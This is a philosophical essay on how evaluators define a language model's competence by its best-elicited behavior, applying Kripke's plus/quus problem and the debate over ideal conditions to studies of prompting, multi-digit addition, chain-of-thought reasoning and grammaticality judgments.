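# Defining a language model's competence by its behavior under best elicitation

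## Favorable conditions and the problem of circularity

How well a language model answers depends a great deal on how it is asked. Evaluators therefore distinguish a model's performance from its competence. Performance is what the model does on a given occasion, measured against a standard of success, and competence is what it knows or can do, whether or not it shows it. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show its competence. Evaluators often treat the elicitation that scored highest, among those they tried or allowed, as the one that reveals what the model really knows. Philosophers of meaning have studied the same approach to human speakers since the 1980s and found a circularity in it. If the favorable conditions are just those in which a speaker's answers are right, they cannot also define which answers are right.

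A small example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. They have to drive, because the car must be there too. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance set at 100 meters. In twenty trials with no further instructions, the model never recommended driving. Giving it the role of an expert adviser changed nothing. Jo then had it fill in four headings before it answered (situation, task, action and result, a scheme that job applicants use to prepare for interviews), and it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. With extra background about the user and the car, it did so in all 20.

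Which answer shows what the model knows? The four headings contain no facts about cars, and Jo attributes their effect to making the model write down what it already has before it moves on. The transcripts fit this explanation. In all 17 successes the model made the car the subject of the line under "task", and in the three failures it wrote about the person. Perhaps the model had the knowledge all along and the bare question failed to bring it out. But one could equally argue that anybody who understands why people go to a car wash does not need to fill in a form first. The favorable condition is also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the next version of the model, found 100 right answers out of 100 with the four headings alone. Inside the longer instructions of a working product, the same headings produced 6 right answers out of 20 in one version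 and none in another. Anyone who takes the 100 out of 100 as the true measure needs a better reason for preferring that condition than the fact that it produces right answers.

### Ways of asking

The first of the four headings is a change to the prompt, the text that a model receives. An evaluator can reword the prompt, add a few worked examples, or ask for intermediate steps before the final answer, which produces a chain of thought. The second is a change in how the evaluator uses the model's probabilities, with no change to the wording of the question. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the decoding settings are the rules for drawing output from those probabilities. They include the temperature, which controls how often the model outputs unlikely pieces, and the number of attempts it gets. The evaluator can also skip the question and read off the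 string probability, the probability that the model assigns to a given sentence. The third is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The fourth is the test setup, the software around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and limits on output.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. The institute wants to test models at the upper limit of their abilities because an evaluator who elicits poorly will underestimate what a skilled malicious user could get them to do.

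In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a later and broader definition by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, in which competence consists of the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance can be better or worse than a person's competence would suggest. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who lacks the knowledge but does well by cheating, and another who has the knowledge but fails from nerves. They think researchers who study language models take account of the first kind of case but overlook the second. Comparisons between models and people can also be made under unequal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points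 to studies in which the human participants received instructions and practice trials but the models received neither.

Since talk of a model's "knowledge" might beg the question, Millière and Rathkopf define competence without the word, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success "under ideal conditions". The definition therefore depends on which conditions count as ideal. Millière and Rathkopf specify them by listing what can impair performance: demands of the test that have nothing to do with the ability, limits on how much computation the model may do before it answers, and other mechanisms inside the network that interfere. A feature of the test counts as an impairing demand only if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. To check the first requirement, an evaluator needs an answer key, the list of labels by which a test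 counts answers as right or wrong. To check the second, the evaluator must decide what the ability is. It is easy enough to decide that a student's nerves are separate from the ability being tested. The car wash case is harder, because no score can show whether applying a known fact about cars to a question about walking is something additional to the knowledge or is what having the knowledge consists in.

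### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the philosophical difficulty its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose a woman has so far added only numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic now suggests that by "plus" she has never meant addition. She has meant quus, which works like this:

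x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she meant quus, the answer consistent with her past use of the word is 5.

Kripke agreed that the suggestion is absurd. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asked which fact that is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 can be right. It is the sum of 68 and 57, regardless of what anyone means by their words. It is also the right reply to the question "68 + 57?", but only if she means addition by "+". The skeptic accepts that 125 is the sum and asks what makes it the right reply. Even if she remembered every sum she ever did, that would not help her answer.

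One natural reply appeals to dispositions, or how a thing would respond if certain conditions held. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, the woman was disposed to say 125 long before anyone asked, and someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say 5. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, states this as the Simple Dispositional Analysis, on which a use of "+" is correct if and only if it accords with the speaker's past dispositions to use the sign.

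Kripke had several objections. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and if the woman is disposed to shrug at them, a shrug becomes the correct answer. Dispositions also show only what a speaker will say, whereas meaning bears on what the speaker ought to say. The objection that matters most for language models is that speakers are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly makes mistakes in addition and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has forgotten to carry the one. But if Smith's dispositions settle what Smith means, as the simple analysis holds, then Smith means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is its correct value. On this analysis, nobody could ever be systematically wrong. Guardo adds that counting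 only the answers a speaker would stand by after reflection does not help, because some speakers never take back their wrong answers and some take back their right ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in Smith's position on the car wash question. It is disposed to recommend walking when asked the bare question. We can call that answer a slip, and the other answer an expression of what the model knows, only if we rank its dispositions.

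### Ideal conditions

The ideal-conditions analysis ranks the answers a speaker is disposed to give. Smith might answer 38 after a night's sleep, with a pencil and some time. The analysis counts the answer Smith was disposed to give in ideal conditions as correct and disregards the tired, hurried ones. This meets the error objection, but rather too easily. If ideal conditions can only be described as those in which the speaker answers correctly, the analysis is circular, because it uses the notion of a correct answer to explain what a correct answer is.

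Kripke considered two ways to specify the favorable conditions. The first is to describe them physically, for example as a brain with a lot of extra matter and a much longer life, so that no number is too big. But nobody knows what such a creature would answer. It might go mad, or start following a rule like quus. The second is to suppose that the speaker acquires the means to carry out her intentions regarding "+". She then gives the sum, provided she intends to add, but that intention is what had to be explained. Beyond this, Kripke offered little more than the prediction that "a little experimentation will reveal the futility of such an effort".

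The analysis is circular if nobody can specify the ideal conditions without mentioning right answers, but Guardo points out that Kripke asserted this can't be done and did not try to prove it. Guardo does not try either, and argues instead that the dispositions the analysis needs do not exist. So a person who can describe favorable conditions in other terms, such as "with a pencil and plenty of time", has a reply to Kripke.

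The philosopher Paul Boghossian set out to close the gap. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, first says what any such set of conditions must achieve. His example is a man called Neil, who means horse by "horse" but who, on dark nights, also applies the word to cows that look like horses. The theory says that Neil means whatever he would apply the word to under optimal conditions. This works only if two requirements hold:

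1. The conditions exclude error. Under them, if Neil judges that something is a horse, it is a horse. Otherwise some cows get into the meaning of his word.
2. The theorist can state the conditions without using the notions of meaning or of mental content, which are what the theory is supposed to explain.

Philosophers have proposed several candidates for favorable conditions, including those in which the speaker learned the word, those in which the mind's mechanisms work as evolution shaped them to, and, more recently, normal conditions as Jared Warren defines them. Asking other speakers doesn't solve the problem, because, as Boghossian points out, whatever fools Neil on a dark night will also fool 17,000 people just like him.

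His argument that no candidate can meet both requirements starts from the observation that what a person comes to believe on seeing something usually depends on what else the person believes. If Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie, he may do so because he believes that magpies look like that, or because he believes that magpies are the only birds in the area. He may even believe that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, just about any sight can lead to just about any thought. Conditions that exclude error about magpies must therefore exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead Neil to mistake something else for a magpie. There is no end to such sets, so the theorist cannot list them and has to exclude them by their content, for example by ruling out any beliefs that would make a currawong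 pass for a magpie. But the second requirement forbids any mention of content. A theorist who could say in purely physical terms which states are beliefs with which content would already have the theory that the ideal conditions were meant to provide.

This is much stronger than Kripke's remark, though Boghossian presents it as the beginnings of an argument. It applies only to attempts to reduce meaning to something else, and Boghossian concludes that meaning resists reduction. He does not claim that there is no such thing as meaning, or that favorable conditions are useless for finding out what Neil means.

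In *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, Podlaskowski (2010) replies that the argument works only against theories that tie each thought to a single disposition. He separates two objections that Boghossian combines. The Infinity Objection is that the list of interfering beliefs never ends. The Circularity Objection is that the only way to shorten the list is to mention beliefs and their contents. Both assume that background beliefs are interference and that the theory has to exclude them. On a network view, the content of the thought "magpie" instead depends on a network of dispositions to apply the word to certain birds, to infer it from some sentences, and to infer others from it. Neil is disposed to think that where there are magpie droppings there are magpies, so droppings can trigger the thought of a magpie when none is in sight. On the network view, this link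 is part of what gives the thought its content, so the theory doesn't need to exclude it.

That weakens the argument from the dependence of beliefs on one another, but it does not specify the ideal conditions. Podlaskowski's formula still refers to dispositions that show themselves "under conditions C", because he too has to separate proper uses of a word from improper ones, and he says he takes no side on the best theory of those conditions. Smith's failure to carry would run through Smith's whole network, but we would still need a standard for counting it as a failure.

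### What an evaluator claims

How much of this applies to language models depends on what the evaluator claims. It is easy to confuse the claims that a model can do a task, that it knows a fact, and that it follows a certain rule.

The claim that a model can add five-digit numbers can be tested without circularity, because the correct sums don't depend on what any model writes. The evaluator can try a hundred prompts, score each against the answer key, and keep the best one. The claim then means that there is a way to get correct sums from this model. This is mostly what the AI Security Institute wants to know, since a malicious user will not care whether the model "really" understands the task.

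An evaluator can check whether a factual answer is true, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a true answer does not show that the model knew the fact. The model may have made a lucky guess, or the question may have revealed the answer. The evaluator therefore needs some other way to show that the answer came from the model rather than the prompt.

Kripke's problem applies in full to the claim that a model follows the rule of addition, and not some rule that agrees with addition up to a point. No outside standard can settle the claim, because the question is which standard the model's own workings embody, and its dispositions are supposed to determine that. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) put a model's training text in the place of the woman's past sums. Success on new test items, even items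 unlike the training text, only makes the finite record longer. They grant that a model has something like dispositions, since training leaves it with probabilities for inputs it has never seen, but the skeptic then asks how anyone knows that its disposition is for plus and not quus. Kripke's own answer for human speakers was that a community keeps correcting its members. Barman and colleagues find no counterpart to this in a test, where a model faces only a fixed record of past judgments. An evaluator who concludes that the model follows addition because it gives sums under favored conditions, and dismisses its other answers as slips, is reasoning in a circle, because the evaluator used addition to decide which answers to count.

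*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing whole families of problems that can be made ever larger without changing the knowledge they require. It also warns that a better score may mean only that the model succeeds over a wider range. This is sensible advice for testing, but it does not answer the skeptic, who can always claim that the model fails on problems larger than any in the test.

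A second distinction is between using favored conditions as evidence of a competence and using them to define it. Boghossian makes the general point in a footnote about pain. People are authoritative about their own pains, yet nobody concludes that a pain consists in the judgment that one is in pain. Similarly, a right answer after a chain of thought may be excellent evidence that a model has an ability without being what having the ability consists in. An optician who tries different lenses until the patient can read the chart is choosing the condition by the answers, which is fine because the letters on the chart do not depend on what the patient says. The problem arises when the favored condition becomes the definition, as it does in Millière and Rathkopf's phrase about ideal conditions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) comes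 close to this when it suggests that a model's competence is naturally located in its string probabilities and its performance in its prompted answers. Anyone who defines competence this way needs to explain why that condition, and no other, is privileged.

The evidence can also be faulty. If a patient overheard the previous patient reading the eye chart aloud, their own reading of it is not evidence about the lens. So two questions apply whenever someone uses a model's behavior under a favored condition to credit it with a competence or deny it one.

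One test of a favorable condition is whether the evaluator can state and justify it without the answer key. Jo's four headings are easy to state this way, since anyone can write them down without knowing whether to walk or drive. They are harder to justify. It is reasonable on general grounds to have a model name its goal before it decides, but the same headings failed inside a longer prompt. The condition would therefore have to be "these headings, and not too much else", and so far the only reason for the second part is that the answers come out wrong without it.

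Some conditions plainly supply the answer. When the model had answered the bare question by recommending walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was on foot, and 95 percent of the wrong answers became right. Jo concedes that this follow-up is leading. Other cases are harder to spot. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Model Says Walk* that a model will also say "drive" if it has merely learned that driving is the safe reply to questions of this sort. They therefore ask a second question without the hidden constraint, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. Jo did not ask one, so the 17 successes out of 20 do not show how far the headings made the model think about the car and how far they biased it toward driving.

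Li and colleagues did not test Jo's headings, but they tried three similar instructions on four models, using 100 such pairs of questions. Only one of the twelve combinations made a model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was four percentage points. They also tried a fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1 then did as well as before on questions where the constraint applied, but it wrongly acted on the constraint 31 percentage points more often on questions where it did not apply. An evaluator who had asked only questions where the constraint applied would have seen no change.

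## Addition, with and without written steps

Suppose a language model adds numbers of up to 20 digits without mistakes but gets most longer sums wrong. It may be following the rule of addition and making mistakes in long sums, as people do. Or it may be perfectly following a different rule that agrees with addition up to 20 digits. Kripke had to invent such a rule, quus, for a speaker who had never given a wrong answer, but for a language model we can construct one from the wrong answers it actually gives.

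Let M(x, y) be the number the model outputs when someone asks it for the sum of x and y. Assume decoding settings that always pick the most probable text, so that the same question always gets the same answer. Now define a function ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y both have at most 20 digits

x ⊕ y = M(x, y), otherwise

Suppose we ask the model to add 1 followed by twenty zeros to itself. Both numbers have 21 digits, and the sum is 2 followed by twenty zeros. If the model drops a zero, its answer is wrong for addition but right for ⊕, because for numbers of this length ⊕ takes whatever value the model outputs. The two functions have the same values up to 20 digits, so any set of examples from that range fits both equally well, however large it is. This includes the training examples if they stop at 20 digits.

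Testing only on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of the kinds that were common in the training data, doesn't distinguish addition from ⊕, since the two differ only outside that range. An evaluator might still favor this condition on the grounds that long sums are an unfair test. The condition "at most 20 digits" seems to meet both of Boghossian's requirements, because it can be stated without mentioning right answers or meanings, and the model makes no errors in that range. But to reach a verdict on a 25-digit sum, the evaluator must say how the model's rule continues, which was the original question. The boundary is also hard to locate in a large model whose training data outsiders have not seen. If the evaluator puts it where the model starts to make errors, the condition depends on the right answers.

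One could fairly object that ⊕ is hardly a rule, since half of its definition is a record of the model's mistakes, but this does not show that the model follows addition. A less contrived rule might fit both the right and wrong answers, and researchers can look for it in the pattern of errors and inside the network.

### Where the training examples stop

Barman and colleagues created this situation on purpose by fine-tuning small models on sums up to a fixed length. They gave OPT-125M a special component for reading and writing numbers and trained it on numbers of up to six digits. It got every test sum in that range right, 59 percent of sums with seven or eight digits, and 1.5 percent with nine or ten. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on sums written as ordinary text with numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76 percent right within that range and none at 21 or 22 digits.

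They argue that a model that had acquired the rule would get worse gradually, as memory or precision gave out, and that a sudden collapse points to something else. The arithmetic supports this for OPT-125M. If an adder makes a mistake in each column with probability *p*, it gets an n-digit sum right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that makes no mistakes in thousands of six-digit sums must have a tiny *p*, and slips at that rate could not reduce its accuracy to 1.5 percent at ten digits.

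Still, longer numbers are harder to read as well as to add, and Barman and colleagues concede that their test does not fully separate the two difficulties. When they gave Qwen3-0.6B an extra signal that marked each digit's column but contained nothing about carrying, it correctly solved 34 percent of problems with 23 and 24 digits, while the ordinary version solved none. How the model generalized from its examples therefore depended on how the network represented positions as well as on the examples.

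*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. An AI agent received practice sums of up to 12 digits and the task of making a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, add exactly. It did so by writing values directly into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on the same practice material, but that version lost accuracy as the numbers got longer. The written-in weights gave the exact sum in every test up to 30 digits, in all ten sessions, although the agent could not run the model on anything longer than 12. The agent could already add, so it did not have to learn addition from the practice sums. This supports the skeptic's point that something other than the sums made the difference, since both methods used the same sums but produced different behavior on longer numbers.

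### Following a supplied rule

Barman and colleagues then put the rule in the prompt. Working from right to left, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, puts the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, deletes the digits it has used, and repeats this until no digits are left. A longer sum needs more rounds but no new operation. The models had to write down the state after every round and then the sum, for 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

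Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 90 percent correct at 5 digits to 39 percent at 35. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 percent to zero. Taken alone, Qwen's decline is roughly what we would expect from an adder that understands the procedure but sometimes slips. At a constant slip rate per digit, 90 percent correct at 5 digits would become about 48 percent at 35, not far from the 39 percent observed.

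At five digits, the written states showed a correct execution of the rule for only 24 of the 90 correct sums. In an appendix, a more lenient check found none, which contradicts that figure. By either count, most of the correct sums did not come from executing the rule correctly. Over all lengths up to 50 digits, Qwen3-32B deleted the used digits correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time, but it got the new carry right in only 49.4 percent of rounds, about as often as if it had written the same carry every time. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 for every digit of the answer, ended in a state that amounts to 100000, and then gave the correct sum, 96460.

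So the model has some other way of adding five-digit numbers, and a correct sum is poor evidence that it followed the rule it was given. An evaluator who read only the final answers would have thought the model followed the rule, when it mostly did not.

A similar gap showed up in word problems. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a matching problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. Barman and colleagues call success at the second step transfer, and they compared it with solving the laboratory problem directly. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent at direct solving, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent at transfer.

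When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's transfer score dropped to 43.5 percent, although it still wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. Its direct score with such numbers was only 36.4 percent, so much of the difficulty was in the calculation itself, and the low transfer score isn't enough to conclude that the model can't apply its own formulas.

### Long sums in current frontier models

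All these models are open and of modest size, and Barman and colleagues switched off the mode in which Qwen3 writes out long reasoning before it answers. The strongest models do much better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten models on October 31, 2026, most of them at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every sum of up to 100 digits right, and every product of numbers of up to 20 digits. They made errors only in longer sums. The table gives the number of correct sums out of 20, with two open models for comparison.

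| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Most of Gemini's failures at 1,000 digits were answers that hit the output limit. They resemble the case of Kripke's speaker, who shrugs when a number is too long to take in. GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's wrong answers were complete, well within the limit, and had the same form as correct ones. For these models, the definition of ⊕ would need a boundary in the hundreds of digits, but it would work just as well.

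Only months earlier, the boundary was much lower. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for sums of up to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Both the models and the instructions differ from Mohsenvand's, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from letting models write more.

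### Written steps as a favored condition

Letting a model write intermediate steps is a recent practice that began with addition. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on sums of one to eight digits. Some models learned to give the answer immediately, while others learned to write out long addition in a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, a model with a scratchpad would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally 86. On sums of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size.

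In 2022, other researchers got a similar effect without further training. Jason Wei and colleagues asked models to reason in steps, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question was enough, even without worked examples, as Khan (2025) recounts in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*.

Steps can help for a good theoretical reason. Today's language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they output. An immediate answer gets only that many operations in a row, however hard the question is. When a model writes a step, the step becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model gets more operations in a row and a place to store results.

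Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of a fixed depth can compute if their parts can take majority votes. What happens with written steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input:

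- If it grows only logarithmically, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any machine that reads the input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.
- If it may grow as any polynomial of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the example of combining many rearrangements of five items, which is like tracking five cups while someone keeps swapping them. The advantage of written steps is not quite certain, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Complexity theorists widely believe that it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list the question as open in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results.

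This looks like what a defender of ideal conditions needs, because "let the model write steps" can be stated and justified without mentioning right answers. The justification is that an immediate answer allows too little computation for some tasks. Letting the model write steps resembles giving Smith, who forgets to carry, a pencil and plenty of time. I think the argument is sound but limited in the case of the five cups. If the task needs more successive operations than the network has layers, a wrong immediate answer is weak evidence about whether the model could carry out the procedure.

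Addition, by contrast, does not need the extra steps. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit of fixed depth can check this for all columns at once. Bie and colleagues accordingly count basic arithmetic among the tasks that modern architectures can in principle solve exactly, and the weights in *Don't Train It, Write It* added 30-digit numbers with no written steps. A model that can do a 35-digit sum only with written steps has not learned a reliable way of adding in one pass, but its architecture does not prevent it from doing so.

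The theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They do not show that a particular model has learned to use written steps, and sometimes the steps lower accuracy. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26 percent of sums right when it answered directly, 14 percent with ordinary step-by-step instructions, and 39 percent with the recursive rule, although it executed most of the rule incorrectly. In Mohsenvand's comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of 220 problems without chain of thought and 3 with it. In all 217 failures with chain of thought, it was still writing when it reached the limit.

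An evaluator can respond by narrowing the condition to the right kind and number of steps, from a model able to use them. Some of this has an independent justification, since a model that ran out of space needed more of it. But the theory doesn't explain why one set of instructions should be right for Qwen3-32B and another wrong. If the evaluator chooses between them by their scores, the evaluator is again using the answer key to set the condition.

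An ideal condition must exclude error, and written steps don't do that either. Mohsenvand proves that if each step has access to the steps before it, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model will always be right. The proof builds a network that looks up the correct result for every step but has an extra component that pushes toward a wrong result, more strongly as the number of steps grows. For any finite set of tests, this component can be made weak enough to change the result only in runs longer than the longest test. The network then passes every test but fails on some longer runs, much as quus differs from addition only beyond the sums anyone has tried.

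The theorem has a counterpart for models that cannot read their earlier steps. In Mohsenvand's own system, a conventional program shows a small model only one column at a time, consisting of two digits and a carry. There are 242 possible inputs of this kind. If the model is right on all of them, the whole system adds numbers of any length correctly, provided the program lays out the columns as intended. The model was right on all 242. This answers the worry that a finite test can never cover infinitely many sums. But the program supplies the repetition and the layout, and Mohsenvand checked the model's results against a table of correct ones. The test therefore establishes that the system adds, which is what an engineer wants, but it takes the standard of correctness from the table rather than from the model's behavior.

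### When written steps lower the score

People agree on the correct answers to addition problems, but correct answers are less clear in default reasoning, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For example, most people would conclude from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, then take it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. This reasoning uses generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, and nobody has a simple account of how many. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, even though most Canadians are right-handed.

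Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models from 2023 and 2024 yes-or-no questions about whether one could reasonably draw such conclusions. Of the 18 models that scored above 75 percent when they answered immediately, 14 did worse with chain of thought, and the 18 lost an average of 11 percentage points. GPT-4 fell by about 13 points from 93.5 percent, and Llama 2 Chat 70B fell by more than 41 from 78. Among the exceptions, one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. The models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem they raise for the argument about computing power does not depend on their age.

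On that argument, the answers with steps should better show what a model can do, whereas the usual practice of taking the highest score favors the immediate answers. Kirkpatrick and Sterken offer two explanations for the higher score of the immediate answers, which they regard as compatible. They suggest that the models overthought the questions, as people sometimes do when they have to put their reasons into words, and that the steps exposed gaps in the models' grasp of the concepts. The immediate answers are the better measure of ability if writing the steps interfered with it, but they overstate it if the steps exposed such gaps.

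Some of their evidence favors the second explanation. They also asked whether the same conclusions follow deductively. They do not, because generics allow exceptions. Models that did well on the original questions tended to do badly on the deductive ones, often by saying yes to both. In the simplest pattern, the Tweety example before the penguin is introduced, the average score was about 80 percent on the original question and 25 percent on the deductive one. At least some of the good scores on immediate answers may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes more than an understanding of defaults.

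What counts as a drop depends on the answer key, which came from the judgments of experts in the literature. Kirkpatrick and Sterken say they take no stand on whether people ought to reason this way, and psychologists have found that people often resist some of these inferences. The key is not arbitrary, since the scores above cover 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken call uncontroversial. Still, in some of the answers marked wrong under chain of thought, the model insisted on deductive proof or asked how frequent the exceptions are, as a strict logician or a statistician might. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether a model that starts to reason like them has lost its competence or changed its standard, because the figures already assume one standard.

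### What happens inside the model

For addition, one could hope to settle the matter by inspecting the network to find the rule it uses. The pattern of errors already gives some clues. Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake account for 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 63 percent of GPT-5's. In one kind, the model shifts one of the numbers a few places sideways before adding. In the other, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. GPT-5 does better when the length of the numbers is divisible by three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. Since the rules of addition don't depend on length in this way, this suggests that some of the errors come from how the model reads the numbers.

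*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a mechanism that would cause errors with carries. People add from right to left, but a language model writes from left to right, so it must output the first digit before it has worked through the carries. According to the paper, models handle this by looking one column ahead. For 147 + 291, the next column is 4 + 9, which produces a carry, so the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the next column is 4 + 5, which produces a carry only if the column after it does. The models make their errors in cases like this, where one column of lookahead is not enough to determine the first digit.

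Other studies disagree about how orderly the process is. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Bie and colleagues, found that a sum activates a "bag of heuristics", several separate and flawed mechanisms that each make the right answer more likely. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that information about different parts of the task can be read from different layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which seems more like a procedure with stages. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that the smaller Gemma-2-2b had not learned a general rule.

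A model may not use the same method for every addition problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a formula to how accuracy declines with length. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but not Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt required Gemini Pro to follow a specific digit-by-digit algorithm, its errors fitted the formula too. The researchers suspect that it otherwise uses different algorithms for different lengths.

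A model can also have the right information in its internal state and still add incorrectly. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with extra signals about numbers. They could then read the last digit of the sum from its internal state 85 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after ordinary training, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers longer than those in its training data.

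These studies do narrow the range of rules a model might be following. A network that followed quus would need some part that responds to numbers from 57 upward, and researchers can check for that. Lookahead by one column is also a far better alternative to addition than ⊕, because anyone can state it without consulting the model's outputs and it predicts which sums will go wrong. That may be all that matters to an evaluator who wants to know when to trust a model's arithmetic.

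Even if a model does add by looking one column ahead, we could say either that it follows the lookahead rule well or that it follows addition badly. A cashier who rounds prices to add up a bill in her head gets wrong totals, but she means to add, since she would accept the till's figure over her own. A description of her method does not include that fact. For a model, the obvious substitute for her intention is its training, which adjusted it toward the sums in its training text. But those sums are finite in number, and they fit other rules as well as they fit addition.

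Kripke raised the same difficulty about calculating machines. A machine can break down, but its parts alone do not determine which of its outputs count as breakdowns. He thought we also have to know what its designer intended. For the weights in *Don't Train It, Write It*, we know the intention. People asked the agent to make the model add, so a wrong sum would have been a fault in the agent's work. Nobody designed the lookahead in a trained model, so we have to apply a standard from outside the model to call it a faulty way of adding rather than a flawless way of doing something else.

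## Grammar, asked about or read from probabilities

The grammar of English depends on how English speakers use the language, whereas the sum of 68 and 57 does not depend on what anyone says. Linguists often study grammar by asking speakers whether a sentence is acceptable. Researchers can ask a language model the same question, or they can measure the probability it assigns to the sentence. In 2023 and 2024, two groups used these two methods on the same models and reached opposite conclusions about how well the models knew English grammar.

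### The dispute

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, which they call davinci2 and davinci3, whether sentences were grammatically correct. The 80 sentences covered eight points of grammar, such as adverb order, and half of them broke a rule. Each model judged each sentence ten times. Davinci2 was right 59 percent of the time, ChatGPT 57 percent and davinci3 56 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. The models also often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

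Three quarters of all the answers were "yes". Davinci3 said yes 89 percent of the time, with about 95 percent accuracy on the grammatical sentences and 17 percent on the ungrammatical ones. Eighty native speakers, who answered the same question by pressing one of two keys, did far better on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules.

They had anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question, and thought it shifted the burden of proof. If researchers can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like abilities.

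In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests its understanding of that term as well as its grammar. They therefore turned the material into minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under test, and counted a model as right if it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. Davinci2 and davinci3 now scored at or near 100 percent on every point of grammar except center embedding, where one clause sits inside another. People had trouble with those sentences too, getting only 47.1 percent right in the original experiment, slightly worse than guessing.

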